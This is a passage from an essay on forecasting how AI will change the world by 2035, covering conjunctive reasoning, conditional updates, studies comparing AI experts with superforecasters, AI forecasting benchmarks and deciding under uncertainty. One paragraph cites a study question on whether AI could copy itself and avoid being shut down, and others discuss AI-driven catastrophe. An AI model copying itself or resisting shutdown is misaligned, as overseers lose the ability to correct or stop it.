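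The total is 7%, nearly twice the figure for the main story alone. A forecaster can compare it with estimates reached in other ways, such as a starting probability from past cases. The expert panel gave, on average, an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans, and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as farming. Those estimates cover five more years and measure importance rather than jobs and schools, but 7% may still be somewhat low. A forecaster who finds a gap like this should look for the step that causes it.

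### Vivid stories and long chains

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would follow. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break.

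The invasion made the break easier to imagine by providing a reason for it. Detailed AI scenarios can have the same effect, because each dated event makes the next one seem natural. Forecasters can guard against this by estimating the probability of the final event on its own before reading the scenario.

People can make the opposite mistake by splitting a claim into too many steps, which can make almost any event look impossible. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 35%. A forecaster who lowers each step to 80% out of caution gets 11%, and one who puts each at 50% because nobody knows gets 0.1%.

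The mistake is worse if some of the steps are alternatives. The rationale FutureSearch's system generated for its 7% for colds was a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements", including difficult biology, a tight timetable and people's reluctance to use the products. But the philanthropists were considering vaccines, nasal sprays and cleaner air, and one of these might be enough. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 27% chance that at least one works, compared with a 0.1% chance that all three do.

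Four or five steps are usually enough. With more, most forecasters will struggle to imagine each conditional world properly, and small errors in the same direction will add up.

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster can calculate from the same numbers how the 7% should change as the answers arrive:

| What the forecaster has learned | Chance that daily life changes by 2035 |
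|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 7% |
| The answer to question 1 is no | 1% |
| The answer to question 1 is yes | 11% |
| Questions 1 and 2 are both yes | 20% |
| Questions 1, 2 and 3 are all yes | 50% |

These figures satisfy the rule behind Carlsmith's check on very low estimates, because the possible new forecasts average out to the present one (60% × 11% + 40% × 1% = 7%).

News that AI does most AI research would be astonishing, but it would raise the forecast by only four percentage points, because the later steps would still be doubtful. Clear evidence that AI does not do most of the research would lower the forecast by six points. The forecaster would learn more about daily life from the answer to the third question, but that answer would come much later.

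Forecasters can also get evidence before the questions resolve. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked eight experts in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much certain test results would change their minds. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as far as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

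The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups then forecast again, supposing that tests had shown AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, rising to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which multiplied their odds by about 2.5 and removed most of the disagreement between the groups.

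Neither group would have learned much from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected AI to reach such a score by 2027.

The two groups disagreed far more about what faster progress would do to society. They considered four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each one, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When they assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the experts' estimates were still many times higher.

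Eighteen people are too few for precise conclusions, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But their disagreement fits the wider argument about diffusion. The superforecasters thought physical barriers and human intervention would prevent extreme effects, while the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Forecasters who already agree about AI research would learn more from watching hospitals, factories and power grids than from watching AI research.

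The next table applies this to the example. The multiplier for month-long projects comes from the superforecasters in the pilot study, and the others are illustrative guesses. Each row changes only one of the four probabilities.

| Evidence | Question affected | Effect on its odds | New chance that daily life changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets another record on a familiar benchmark | 1 | × 1.1 | 7% |
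| AI beats researchers on open-ended month-long projects | 1 | × 2.5 | 9% |
| The recent acceleration at Anthropic fades during 2027 | 1 | ÷ 3 | 4% |
| Cautious organisations rely on AI soon after it meets their standards | 3 | × 3 | 10% |

METR's time horizon deserves more weight than most benchmarks, because its record is long enough to show changes in the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project thinks the measure has flaws but still considers it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Announcements by company leaders deserve little weight, because the leaders would probably make them whether or not the claim about 2035 was true.

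Forecasts also change when forecasters revise their methods, sometimes by more than new evidence would change them. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the group's model moved its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence had. A forecaster who keeps a written record should note whether each revision came from a new method or new evidence, so that no one mistakes a correction to the model for a discovery about the world.

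Forecasters should also account for political decisions. Nardo points out that the AI Futures Project's models take the political response as given instead of predicting it. If a forecaster accepts a 50% chance of some milestone without a slowdown, but thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the forecast should be 80% × 50%, or 40%.

### Sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether well-informed people agree more after going through each other's reasoning. The topic was the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The worried participants were specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism movement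 and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' from 25% to 20%. Six worriers lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

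Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worrier 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

They disagreed about what would happen next. The worriers' median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The worriers started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

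Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and many familiar milestones in AI ability were even less useful. Both groups said they would learn a lot from finding out whether people they respected had changed their minds.

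The study was small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The participants also forecast catastrophe, a much narrower outcome than an unrecognisable world. The groups were much closer when forecasting a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worriers 40%.

Two forecasters can differ hugely on the final number without differing hugely at any one step. In the example about 2035, an enthusiast might answer the four questions with 90%, 90%, 70% and 80%, which gives 45%. A sceptic who answers 30%, 30%, 5% and 30% gets about 0.1%. If they compare their separate answers, they can see that they differ most about economic growth, which is more useful to argue about than "superintelligence" in general.

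### Can AI make the forecast?

AI systems have recently become very good at short-range forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters still ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Shortly before, Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need another 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

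ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of forecasts about real events. The top-ranked system in July, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index and the typical superforecaster scored 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. Perfect foresight would score 100, and always saying 50% would score 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so even the best forecasters are far from perfect foresight.

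The comparison with people is shaky because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better, and that they rarely updated their predictions. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself admits that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

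Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy betting markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten those prices. The superforecasters had not beaten them either, so the result reflects a weakness of the test as much as of the AI systems.

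The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals each still beat every AI system, so the best people may have kept a small lead.

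These contests use questions that resolve soon enough to score, so a good record on them may not carry over to questions about 2035. Alexander noted in July that there is much less data on how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events.

The method in this section depends on conditional forecasting, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among the AI abilities that researchers still need to test. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters. They expected a better measurement within a few months.

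Causal forecasting is harder still. Suppose an AI predicts that a catastrophe is more likely if governments slow AI development than if they do not. That could be true because governments would slow it only after a frightening accident, when the danger was already high. The slowdown might still make everyone safer. A policymaker needs to know what effect the slowdown would have, and the conditional forecast does not show that.

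Researchers can't rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times. This directly measures the decision's effect, although the real world is much harder to predict than a game.

Forecasts of AI progress can also be too low. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and that it solved one in September. Relying on AI forecasters for the first two questions about 2035 could therefore repeat human forecasters' mistakes.

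Forecasts about AGI may have a lot of room for improvement. A close football match depends partly on luck, which no forecaster can foresee. Alexander suggests in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that questions about AGI may involve very little luck of this kind. Someone with an extraordinary understanding of economics, for instance, might be able to work out whether cheap AI labour would replace human workers or make them more productive. But even if such a forecaster existed, other people would have trouble recognising them before the outcomes were known.

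Harford also points out that much of the value of a forecast comes from working it out. A company that asks an AI about 2035 and gets "7%" has not learned which of the four steps its managers doubt, or what they would do if the first two came true.

### Acting before the answer is known

People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on a forecast. Suppose preparing for very fast change costs a city £1 million and would save it £200 million if the change came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.5%, so someone who says 1% and someone who says 25% should both support it. If it would save only £20 million, the threshold rises to 5%, and only the person who says 25% should support it. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity, because both were far too high.

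Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive in time to be used. If a government needs four years to build a system for supporting people who lose their jobs, and expects two years' warning of mass unemployment, it has to start two years before the warning. The World Bank would publish the 2034 growth figure used in the example during 2035, too late to help anyone prepare for changes in 2034.

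Organisations can also decide in advance how they will respond to an outcome. A university might agree that if the answer to question 1 is yes, it will review every degree course within a year. Such an agreement requires almost no work until then, and it makes it harder for people to move the threshold once the evidence becomes inconvenient.

Some preparations are useful at either speed:

| Preparation | If change is fast | If change is slow |
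|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators regular access to AI companies | Governments get earlier warning | Governments have better evidence against false alarms |
| Make unemployment support rise automatically when employment falls | Help arrives without waiting for a new law | Help arrives in the next ordinary recession |
| Fix security flaws in widely used software | Attackers with powerful AI have fewer openings | Ordinary criminals have fewer openings |
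| Find faster ways to test drugs safely | AI's discoveries reach patients sooner | So do discoveries by people |

Other choices work out well only if the world changes at a particular speed. Someone who stops saving for retirement because they expect the world to be unrecognisable by 2035 could be poor in 2045 if it is still fairly ordinary. A hospital that signs a thirty-year contract for offices based on today's staffing could be paying for empty ones by then if change is fast. A shorter contract may cost more each year, but the hospital can change its plans when it knows more.

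People's forecasts matter more when they are deciding whether to delay powerful AI. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by verifying what data centres do. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%, which dismayed him because his movement had recently put its money and energy into achieving one. He decided the question was probably unlike those the systems are good at.

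Even a correct forecast that a treaty has a 1% chance would not show that the campaign was pointless. The forecasters may already have allowed for the campaign's work, and without it the chance might have been 0.5%. To decide whether to continue, the campaigners need to know how much difference their own efforts make, and no AI system has yet been shown to answer causal questions reliably.
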